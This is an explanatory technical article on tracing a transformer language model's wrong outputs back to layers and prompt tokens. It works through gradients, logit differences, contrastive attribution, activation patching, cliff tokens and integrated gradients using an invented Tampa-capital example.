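# Tracing a Language Model's Errors to Layers and Tokens with Gradients

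## What does it mean to trace a wrong output back through a transformer?

A transformer language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Tracing an error means starting from one wrong token and working backwards through the arithmetic that produced it, scoring the words of the prompt and the model's intermediate states by how strongly each pushed the output towards the mistake. Many such traces use gradients, the same derivatives used to train the model. The technique belongs to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. It is useful because a failed benchmark question shows that a model went wrong but gives very little idea of where in the model the error arose.

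Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, gave prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Gemma-3-4B-it, an open-weight Google model with roughly four billion parameters. For Dallas, the model correctly answers Austin. In an invented example of an error, the model is asked about Tampa and answers "Florida" instead of "Tallahassee". It may have worked out the state and stopped there, but other explanations fit the output just as well. The word "capital" may have had too little influence, "state" may have had too much, or the model may favor "Florida" after almost any mention of Tampa. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, give this ambiguity as a reason for looking inside the model, since the same visible failure can have quite different internal origins.

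### From prompt to next token

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, in its embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. In Gemma-3-4B-it, each vector has 2,560 numbers. From then on, the model works only with a sequence of vectors, one per token position.

Those vectors pass through 34 layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process in terms of a *residual stream*: each position has a running sum, and every layer adds something to it. Write $h_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, which is its *hidden state*. A layer makes two additions in turn, one from an attention sublayer and one from a feed-forward sublayer:

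$$m_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(h_1^{l-1},\dots,h_i^{l-1}), \qquad h_i^l = m_i^l + \mathrm{FFN}^l(m_i^l)$$

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vectors by learned matrices, takes dot products between the current position and every position up to and including it, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then adds up transformed copies of the vectors in proportion to those weights. No position can use information from later ones. In the Tampa prompt, the model makes its prediction at the last position, the word "is", which starts with no information about Tampa, so that information has to arrive through attention.

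The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, then multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of this sublayer as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies a vector to add for each pattern present.

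Before each sublayer, the model also normalises the vector. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. Many current models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. Normalisation complicates tracing because it divides every component's output by a quantity that depends on everything else in the stream, so one component's effect can't be fully separated from the effects of the others.

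After the last layer the model normalises the hidden state at the final position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary entry. The result is a raw score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. Softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability, while other settings draw one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the prompt and the whole computation runs again, so a wrong "Florida" becomes part of the input for every later token.

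Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which makes the logit of "Florida" minus the logit of "Tallahassee" a convenient summary of this error (treating each name as a single token). Tan and colleagues write such a *logit difference* as

$$\Delta = h \cdot (w_{\text{Florida}} - w_{\text{Tallahassee}})$$

where $h$ is the final vector and each $w$ is a column of the unembedding matrix. A difference of 1 makes "Florida" about 2.7 times as probable as "Tallahassee". Choosing the two tokens is easy here and a good deal harder in a long answer.

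### Gradients and the backward pass

The gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to a number earlier in the computation is the rate at which $\Delta$ changes when that number changes by a very small amount.

A made-up model whose hidden state is a single number shows how this works. The state starts at $h_0 = 2$. One layer adds $0.1h_0^2$, which gives $h_1 = 2.4$, and the final step multiplies by 3, so $\Delta = 7.2$. We compute the gradient backward from the output. $\Delta$ changes by 3 for each unit of $h_1$, and $h_1$ changes by $1 + 0.2h_0 = 1.4$ for each unit of $h_0$. (The 1 is there because the residual stream carries $h_0$ forward unchanged; the 0.4 comes from the layer.) The gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to $h_0$ is the product of these two rates, 4.2. Raising $h_0$ by 0.01 raises $\Delta$ by about 0.042, which matches the gradient. Raising it by 1 raises $\Delta$ by 4.5 instead of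 4.2, because the layer's output is a curve and the gradient is its slope only at $h_0 = 2$.

Multiplying local rates in this way is the chain rule. In a real network a number near the bottom reaches the output by an enormous number of routes, and as Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, set out, the gradient is the sum over all routes of the product of the rates along each one. Nobody lists the routes. *Backpropagation* starts at the output and moves back a layer at a time, keeping for each hidden state one gradient vector that already accounts for everything above it. If $g_i^l$ is the gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to $h_i^l$, a single step back through a transformer layer is

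$$g_i^{l-1} = \sum_{j \ge i} \left(J_{ji}^{l}\right)^{\top} g_j^{l}$$

Here $J_{ji}^l$ is a *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives that relates a small change in position $i$'s input vector to the layer to the resulting change in position $j$'s output vector. The sum runs over position $i$ and all later positions because attention lets those positions use information from position $i$.

Computing gradients takes far fewer runs of the model than nudging each number in the hidden states separately. If the Tampa prompt is ten tokens long, its hidden states hold 10 × 34 × 2,560 = 870,400 numbers, and nudging them one at a time would take that many extra runs. One forward pass and one backward pass give every gradient. Ancona and colleagues mention methods that alter the input piece by piece and rerun the network each time, which can take hours for a single image.

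All of these are gradients with respect to *activations*, the numbers the model computes for each prompt. Training instead uses gradients with respect to *weights*, the entries of the model's matrices, which are the same for every prompt. An optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for a language model measures how improbable the correct next token was. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (2018) notes that training software can just as easily compute derivatives with respect to the input, so it can also be used for diagnosis.

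Activation gradients and weight gradients are easy to confuse. An activation gradient at the "Tampa" position shows whether a slightly different vector there would have reduced the lead of "Florida" in this run. A weight gradient shows which matrix entries training would change to make "Tallahassee" more likely next time. Changing those entries would also alter the answers to other prompts that use them, and a weight with a large gradient on the Tampa question may help the model answer many of those prompts correctly.

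### Several questions in one

The question "Where did the error come from?" is therefore ambiguous. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes separate research communities that score input features, internal components and training data, and argues that they apply much the same mathematics to different objects. For a language model, it helps to split the internal components into the states that arise in one run and the weights that persist across runs.

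Tracing the error to the prompt means finding which words favoured "Florida" over "Tallahassee". "Tampa" presumably matters a good deal, and a score near zero for "capital" would be interesting. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, has a similar example from grammar. If a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", a high score on "cabinets" would suggest that the verb agreed with the wrong noun.

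Each combination of layer and token position is a cell in a grid, with layers as rows and token positions as columns. The same information can be present in two cells but affect the answer from only one. On questions like the Dallas one, Zahedi and colleagues could decode the name of the state or country from Gemma both at the city's token and at the final position. Replacing that name with another at the city token could redirect the answer in 92 to 98 percent of cases, but the model did not use the name at the final position. The experiments included only questions that Gemma answered correctly, so they don't show whether a failure like the imagined Tampa one would follow the same pattern.

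Someone who wants to edit the model permanently would trace an error to the weights, and someone who suspects the data would trace it to the training examples. The direct test of a training example is to delete it, retrain the model and compare, but this is too expensive at scale, so researchers approximate the result with weight gradients. Suspicions about the data can be hard to confirm. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied factual errors in eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the final hidden state over all their questions and found that this average already favoured the wrong token in 67 to 82 percent of the failures, with a lean towards tokens that are common in text. This suggests an influence from the training data, but when they removed the direction associated with token frequency from the final state, the right token won in only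 1.7 to 5.4 percent of failures.

### Activation patching and the logit lens

*Activation patching*, one of two other tools often used alongside gradients, replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures the change in output. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), an activation saved from the prompt "The Louvre is in" is inserted while the model runs "The Colosseum is in", to see whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". For the Tampa error, one could insert the hidden state at "Dallas" into the Tampa run. If the answer became "Austin", the error would come from what the model had computed at the city token by that layer; if it became "Texas", the error would come from somewhere else. The result also depends on the layer. When Zahedi and colleagues copied the state at "Japan" over the one at "Russia"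 in a question about capitals, the model answered "Tokyo" for copies up to layer 21 and "Moscow" from layer 22 on, by which point later positions already held the information needed for the answer.

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a hidden state from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a next-token distribution for every cell of the grid. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these readings can be noisy in early layers, and distinguishes the layer where an answer becomes visible from the component that wrote it into the stream. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) runs into this problem with a 32-layer model that got a number comparison right in one prompt format and wrong in another. At layer 25, the first token of the right answer had a probability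 of 22.2 percent in the good format and 0.3 percent in the bad one, which left open whether layer 25 caused the failure or was only the first place it showed.

### Sensitivity, contribution and cause

Ancona and colleagues give an example in which two reasonable scores rank the same inputs in opposite order. Someone puts 100,000 dollars into one investment, which multiplies the money by 1.05 over ten years, and 1,000 dollars into another, which multiplies it by 10. The final capital is 115,000 dollars. An extra dollar would have added far more to that total in the second investment, so the second has the higher *sensitivity*, which is what a raw gradient measures. But the first has the higher *contribution*, because 105,000 of the 115,000 dollars came from it.

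We can't tell from either number what would have happened without the first investment, which is the question about *cause*. If the 100,000 dollars had never existed, the investor would have ended up with 10,000. If a bank would otherwise have moved the money into a deposit with the same return, the investor would still have ended up with 115,000, yet the contribution is 105,000 dollars in both cases.

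Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads, which do little until a researcher disables the head that normally does a job, and then take over part of that job. In one study they cite, the backup heads compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect. A head can therefore contribute heavily to the output "Florida" even though removing it changes the logit difference only a little.

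Sensitivity and contribution also differ inside a network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises cars. Sensitivity explains "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not what makes it a car at all. Multiplying the gradient by the value gives the exact contribution in a linear model, such as the investments, but only an estimate in a nonlinear one. In the one-number model above, gradient times value is 4.2 × 2 = 8.4, while setting $h_0$ to zero lowers $\Delta$ by only 7.2.

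A model can write a wrong answer even when the right one is readable in its middle layers. In 23 to 42 percent of the failures that Ruscio and Thompson examined, the logit lens gave the right token a higher peak score in those layers than any of several decoy answers of the same kind.

So a claim about cause needs an intervention. In Bau Lab's simple version, if a trace gives "France" a high score in a question about its capital, you change the word to "Italy" and check that the answer becomes "Rome". Restoring a component to its state in a successful run tests whether that component is sufficient to bring back the right answer, and corrupting it in a successful run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If the right answer needs both of two components, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but corrupting either one breaks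 it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one doesn't break it.

The choice of substitute also matters, because an intervention only tests the difference between the original and its replacement. Replacing "Tampa" with "Miami" leaves the right answer, Tallahassee, unchanged. If the model now answers correctly, the error has to do with Tampa in particular. If it writes "Florida" again, the error more likely has to do with the state itself or with how the model handles the word "capital".

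## Which output token is the error, and what should it be compared with?

A backward pass has to start from a single number. The model outputs a list of logits at each position, so anyone tracing an error must first reduce that list to one number. They must also decide which position in the answer to start from, and both choices change the scores.

### Three quantities to differentiate

In a version of the Tampa question with a made-up vocabulary of three tokens, the logits are 4 for "Florida" (wrong), 3 for "Tallahassee" (right) and 0 for the other token. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. We could differentiate the logit of the wrong token, the loss on the right token (the negative logarithm of its probability, as in training) or the logit difference between the two.

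| Quantity | Value | Gradient with respect to the three logits |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Florida" | 4 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Loss on "Tallahassee" | 1.33 | (0.72, −0.73, 0.01) |
| Logit difference | 1 | (1, −1, 0) |

In the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, each token's entry is its probability, minus 1 for the right token. Everything earlier in the model affects the output only through the logits, so each entry is the weight given to an earlier state's effect on the matching logit when computing that state's score.

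For simplicity, suppose that each logit is the sum of what three words in the prompt add to it, and that none of these words affects the third token.

| Word | Adds to "Florida" | Adds to "Tallahassee" | Score from the wrong logit | Score from the loss | Score from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.03 | 0 |
| "Tampa" | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.08 | 1.5 |
| "capital" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.37 | −0.5 |

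Scored by its effect on the wrong answer's logit alone, "is" is the most important word, but it raises the right answer's logit just as much, perhaps because it only signals that a place name comes next. "Capital" helps the right answer, "Tallahassee", more than the wrong one, but its score is also positive, so it looks like support for the error. If we instead use the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's, "is" scores about zero and "capital" scores negative.

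The same cancellation happens inside the model. Any part of the final vector that raises both logits equally adds nothing to the difference, which is partly why Tan and colleagues chose it. The difference also picks up errors caused by a component that lowers the right answer's logit. For example, a component that lowers the logit for "Tallahassee" by 1 and leaves the one for "Florida" unchanged scores 0 on the wrong logit and 1 on the difference. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) introduces a method for tracing single logits and lists such suppressive components among the things the method misses.

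The loss also contrasts the right token with all the others, weighted by their probabilities. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes a similar point about softmax probabilities in image classifiers. In the example, the loss gives almost the same result as the difference, scaled down by about a quarter, because two tokens hold 99 percent of the probability. If "Florida" had a probability of 0.3, "Tallahassee" 0.1 and dozens of other tokens shared the remaining 0.6, two thirds of the weight set against "Tallahassee" would fall on tokens the model didn't write.

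A single logit's absolute level is also arbitrary, since adding 10 to every logit changes no probability. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily without changing the loss or its gradient. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier, where an added term made all the logits depend strongly on one corner of a late layer without changing the output probabilities. Nobody would train a language model to do this on purpose, but a trace of one logit may still partly describe an offset that has no effect on the output.

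*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) removes the offset by subtracting the average unembedding column from the target token's column. This doesn't remove what the two answers share with each other but not with other tokens, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, "is" would still score almost 2 in the example.

Using the logit, log-probability or probability of the same output token can give quite different rankings of the prompt tokens. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, compared these rankings on 120 factual questions put to OLMoE-1B-7B, using integrated gradients, which averages gradients over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the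 log-probability and the probability. Only about half of the five top-ranked tokens stayed the same.

The last of those correlations is surprising because, at any single input, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so the two must rank the tokens identically. Averaging over inputs makes the rankings differ, because the probability changes from one input to the next. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error, which Nguyen found to be large for this method on this model. In a trace that uses only the gradient at the real input, choosing between a probability and its logarithm wouldn't change the order, but choosing a logit instead of either still could.

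### Contrastive explanation

The idea of comparing an outcome with an alternative comes from work on how people explain things. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) calls the event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*, and argues that naming the foil lets an explanation leave out many factors.

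Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this to next-token prediction. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary gradient score is usually highest for the last word, "from", which explains the "-ing" but hardly explains the choice of verb. The influential word was "dog" when they compared "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when they compared it with "walking". The calculation needs only ordinary gradients, since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the two gradients.

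They tested the method on sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word should matter, such as "teenagers" for the choice between "themselves" and "herself". Contrastive scores matched the grammar better overall in both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and in most cases the gain was larger when the deciding word was further back. They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Over 4,000 judgements, accuracy was 61.4 percent with no explanation, 64.0 percent with ordinary gradient × input scores and 65.6 percent with contrastive ones. Making the scores contrastive in a method based on erasing words raised accuracy from 63.1 to 64.6 percent. These gains are statistically significant but small. On the items GPT-2 got wrong, which matter most for tracing errors, contrastive gradient scores raised accuracy from 49.8 to 52.3 percent, where guessing would give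 50.

*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) reports no difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations of text classifiers. This may be because a classifier chooses among a few labels, so a contrast has much less to remove than when a model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

The foil also determines what the trace is about. We can compare "Florida" with "Tallahassee" to investigate why the model gave a state instead of its capital. If we compared it with "Georgia", we would be investigating why the model gave this particular state, and "Tampa" would presumably get most of the credit. That trace could also be accurate, but it would be irrelevant to the error.

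### Choosing the tokens in real failures

Tan and colleagues had to choose these two tokens for hundreds of failures by Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The failures came from four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions such as "use no commas", MATH tests mathematics, and EvalPlus tests coding. In GAIA2, the model acts as an agent with apps and tools, and the input averages more than 12,000 tokens.

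The error token is the first generated token at which the output goes wrong. Four large models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) each propose one, and people check the cases where at least two agree. To find the contrast token, the researchers try the failing model's ten most likely tokens at that position, in order of likelihood, and take the first whose substitution corrects the answer. If none does, they try the top ten from a larger Qwen3 model, and if that fails too, they choose by hand.

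The logit difference must also exceed 1. One reason for this threshold is that a change in numerical precision alone can shift logits by up to about 0.5. The invented Tampa example has a difference of exactly 1, so it would narrowly fail this test.

| Benchmark | Failures collected | Two models agree exactly | Two models agree within 3 tokens | Excluded: no error token | Excluded: no contrast token | Usable |
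|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 74.3% | 89.2% | 0% | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| MATH | 91 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 6.7% | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 57.4% | 86.7% | 43.3% | 36.8% | 19.6% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | not reported | not reported | 5% | 68% | 17.0% |

Most of the other excluded cases had either an answer that never ended or a logit difference below the threshold. The published shares don't add up exactly to the survival rates.

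The agreement figures are far above the 1 to 8 percent expected by chance. But agreement requires only two of the four models to match, and people rejected about a fifth of the exact matches on code and mathematics. A gap of three tokens can also distort a gradient trace. If the trace starts three tokens after the mistake begins, the mistake is already part of the input, and the trace will assign it credit that belongs to whatever led the model to write it.

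Nguyen found that when a model's own earlier output can receive credit for the next token, it receives 29 percent of the total on average, compared with 25 percent for the question. Treating such a trace as an account of what mattered in the prompt is a mistake Nguyen calls the *self-attribution fallacy*. The remedy is to hold the earlier output fixed and score only the prompt. This also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, which had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the ranking in the first trace.

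On IFEval, GAIA2 and MATH, failures were most often excluded because they had no usable contrast token, while on EvalPlus the more common reason was that no error token could be identified. The remaining failures are ones that a single different token would have fixed. Failures where the model couldn't have finished the task from any starting point are left out, so the failure patterns that Tan and colleagues describe apply to about two fifths of the failures on MATH and a fifth on the other three benchmarks.

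They considered loosening the rule. For 12 randomly chosen failures, they tried three other contrast tokens each, and on average 7.51 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the error stayed the same. This is encouraging, but 12 cases is very few, and the test covers only the tokens that favoured the error. Changing the contrast token doesn't change the error token's half of the difference, so we would expect those scores to be fairly stable. The effect of a word that should have helped the right answer more, like "capital" in the Tampa question, shows up mainly in the contrast token's half, which the test didn't examine.

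Requiring the contrast token to put the model back on a correct course does guard against alternatives that don't affect the outcome. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that splits its probability between "company" and "company's", though the answer is the same after either. Its test, similar to that of Tan and colleagues, is to substitute the token, let the model continue and check whether the outcome changes.

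A right answer can also begin in several ways. Yeom and colleagues (2026), cited in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that errors often reflect probability spread over different surface forms. Suppose "Florida" has a logit of 4 and three ways of starting the right answer each have a logit of 3. Greedy decoding writes "Florida", even though the three together are more probable, by a ratio of 60 to 55. Someone who traced "Florida" against only one of them would be looking for the source of a preference for the wrong fact, which the model doesn't have. One could instead compare "Florida" with all three at once, replacing the single logit with the logarithm of the sum of their exponentiated logits. The starting weights are then 1 for "Florida" and −1/3 for each of the others.

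### Cliff tokens

Another way to find where an answer went wrong is to measure the model's chances at every token. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, did this for seven models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 230 mathematics problems. After each token of an answer they let the model finish 64 times and counted how often it reached the right result. If $\hat p_{t-1}$ and $\hat p_t$ are the success rates just before and just after token $t$, the token is a *cliff token* when

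$$\hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

The square root estimates the sampling noise in the drop. In practice the threshold lies between 0.18 and 0.24.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to add up the distinct prime divisors of 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It writes a 7 where the 3 should be and ends with 22 instead of 25. Its success rate collapses at that wrong 7, so the cliff token is also the visible mistake.

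For wrong answers that contained a cliff token, Ko and colleagues started new attempts just before and just after the first cliff token. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, 60 percent of single attempts succeeded from before the cliff and 23 percent from after it. Some gap is expected by definition, since they selected these tokens because the success rate fell there. But the new attempts were independent of the ones used for selection, so they confirm that the drops were mostly real. The models always found the right answer within 64 attempts from before the cliff, which was also nearly guaranteed, because the success rate can drop by 0.18 only if it was at least 0.18 before.

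A cliff is often at a different token from the visible error. In one answer by Qwen3-4B to a competition problem, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, and neither was the miscalculated number, 443. The model then wrote "But wait", corrected itself and got the right answer. Of the 358 answers with at least one cliff token, 47.2 percent had several and 32.4 percent ended correctly. *Critical Tokens Matter*, an earlier study that also used repeated continuations, found that the tokens with the most influence on a wrong result differ substantially from conventional error tokens. Its *critical tokens* mark the point where the chance of success has already reached zero. Restarting before the first cliff token rescued more answers than restarting before the critical token in 18 of the 19 settings where Ko and colleagues could compare them.

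Ko and colleagues also sort cliff tokens by how the model came to write them, which affects what a gradient trace can explain. With Llama-3.1-8B, 52.8 percent of cliff tokens were picked by random sampling even though the model gave another token a higher probability. With Qwen3-8B, only 17.7 percent were of this kind, and in 47.9 percent of cliffs the model gave the token it wrote a probability close to 1. If sampling picked the error over a more probable token that was good, the trace has no mistaken preference to explain. Tan and colleagues avoid this problem by using greedy decoding.

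Cliff tokens could replace other models' judgement in choosing where to start a trace, but finding them takes a lot of computation. The study used 4,047 GPU hours for 1,610 answers, or about two and a half hours per answer. Checking only every few tokens missed most of the cliffs, even at intervals of four tokens.

### Errors with no single starting token

Some failures contain no cliff because the model's success rate is low from the start. Llama-3.2-1B's success rate stayed below 5 percent throughout all 30 of its wrong answers to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

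In other answers, the chance of success declines gradually. When Ko and colleagues measured the success rate only every four tokens, about 40 percent of the stretches with a significant fall contained no cliff token. They attribute these falls to small drops adding up. A gradient trace from any one token in such a stretch explains only part of the failure.

The first false statement may also come well after the decision that led to it. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) found that the sharpest disagreements between a weaker and a stronger model peaked about 5 percent of the way into the output and had nearly returned to the ordinary level by 20 percent. The paper interprets this pattern as a difference in planning. If a model chooses an unsuitable method in its second sentence and makes an arithmetic slip in its tenth, a token in either sentence could reasonably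 count as the error.

For agents, the natural unit of error is larger than a token. *SearchAuditor* (2026) studies failures in long web searches and looks for the earliest decisive step, the message after which later errors mostly continue the same decision. If a search tool returns misleading evidence, the step is the message that requested the search or the one that accepted the evidence, never the tool's output. But a message can contain hundreds of tokens, so tracing it with gradients still requires reducing it to one number.

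One option is to add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the passage, as *DeltaTrace* (2026) does for spans and whole responses. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the same sum, and its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. However, the gradient of a token's log-probability shrinks towards zero as its probability approaches 1, so a token with a probability near 1 adds little to the gradient of the sum, even if it states the wrong fact.

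*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which traces outputs to training data, addresses this problem by replacing $\log p$ with the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient doesn't shrink in this way. For "Florida" in the three-token example, the gradient of the log-odds is (1, −0.95, −0.05), close to that of the logit difference.

Summing log-probabilities over one passage still provides no contrast token, so the score reflects everything that made the model write the passage, including whatever a correct passage would also have needed. Subtracting the score of a corrected passage would restore the comparison, but the two passages may differ in length, and every extra token lowers the sum. Tan and colleagues leave contrasts between whole phrases or reasoning steps to future work.

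## How do gradients divide responsibility among input tokens?

Once the output tokens to compare have been chosen, a backward pass gives each prompt token a gradient vector as long as its embedding, which is 2,560 numbers in Gemma-3-4B-it. A trace has to reduce each vector to a single score. The common ways of doing this can give different results for which words mattered, and even for whether a word pushed the model toward the error or away from it.

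### Gradient norm

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $g_i$ the gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to $x_i$. The simplest score is the length of the gradient vector, $\|g_i\|$, which takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Jacobian Scopes* that this length measures how much a small change to the embedding can raise $\Delta$. Moving the embedding a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of $g_i$ raises $\Delta$ by about $\varepsilon\|g_i\|$, the largest increase possible for a move of that size.

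The score is a norm, so it is never negative. If a small move raises $\Delta$, the opposite move lowers it by the same amount, and the norm is the same for both. A high score therefore shows that the output is sensitive to a word, but not whether the word pushed the model towards "Florida" or "Tallahassee".

### Gradient × input

To get a sign, we can estimate what would happen to $\Delta$ without the word. If each embedding changes by a small amount $\delta_i$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

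$$\Delta(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_n+\delta_n) \approx \Delta(x_1,\dots,x_n) + \sum_i g_i \cdot \delta_i$$

If we replace the embedding of "Tampa" with zeros and leave the others alone, the change for that token is $\delta_i = -x_i$. Under the expansion, the predicted drop in $\Delta$ is then $g_i \cdot x_i$, which is called the gradient × input score. A positive score means that the word pushed the model towards the error token, and a negative score means that it pushed the model towards the contrast token. The score takes the same amount of computation as the norm.

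The two scores can differ a lot, as an invented case with two-number embeddings shows:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tampa" | (2, 0.1) | (0.5, −3) | 3.04 | 0.7 |
| "capital" | (1, 1) | (−0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −0.7 |

"Tampa" has a long gradient mainly because $\Delta$ is sensitive to the second number of its embedding. That number is only 0.1, so it contributes little. "Tampa" is about six times as important as "capital" when measured by the gradient's norm, but gradient × input gives the two words contributions of equal size and opposite sign.

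The name "gradient × input" also refers to a different score. Liu and colleagues multiply the two vectors number by number and take the length of the result, which gives 1.04 for "Tampa" and 0.5 for "capital" but again loses the sign. A published heatmap may use either version, so it helps to check which one.

The weak point in the derivation is the step to zero, because a Taylor expansion is accurate for small changes and erasing a word is a large one. The scores are also often noisy. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to gradient shattering, in which the gradient of a network with many layers can change erratically between two nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, averages the gradient over many copies of the input with random noise added, which requires a backward pass for each copy.

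### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient can also be zero where the input plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give this example with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ its slope is 0, so the gradient norm and gradient × input are both 0, even though the input is responsible for the whole output: setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The function has *saturated*, meaning that increasing the input further doesn't change the output.

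Similarly, if an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to "Tampa", a gradient assigns little credit to whatever made the head attend there, because a small change in the score before the softmax barely changes the attention weight. The weight $s$ changes with its own score at a rate of $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 when $s$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $s$ is 0.99.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a remedy, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

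$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i}\Delta\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, the full rise in the function. As with gradient × input, a positive score means support for the error token, but relative to the baseline.

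Software approximates the integral by adding up gradients at a number of points. With five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the average slope is 0.4, so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. The error is easy to catch because exact scores add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property *completeness* and recommend checking it and adding points if the sum is off. They found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum within 5 percent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each point needs its own forward and backward pass, which takes a lot of compute for prompts as long as those in GAIA2.

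Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Since $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the straight line from the baseline, integrated gradients gives it the entire output of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. Another method switches the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects. The output stays at 0 until both are on, so this method gives each input ½. Both divisions add up to the output, and the researchers concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". The same problem arises when a language model makes an error only if two words appear together.

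### The baseline problem in text

For an image classifier, a black image is a reasonable baseline because it is a valid image with nothing in it. Text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues used all-zero embeddings, though they noted that these correspond to no valid text. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so an all-zero embedding is the extreme case of an unimportant word.

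Points between the baseline and the prompt are not text either. A vector 30 percent of the way from zero to the embedding of "Tampa" is not any token's embedding, and the model never received such an input in training. If the baseline is a real prompt, such as the Dallas question, both end points are text, but the midpoint between "Dallas" and "Tampa" still isn't a word. Ferrando and colleagues cite two later versions of the method adapted to discrete text.

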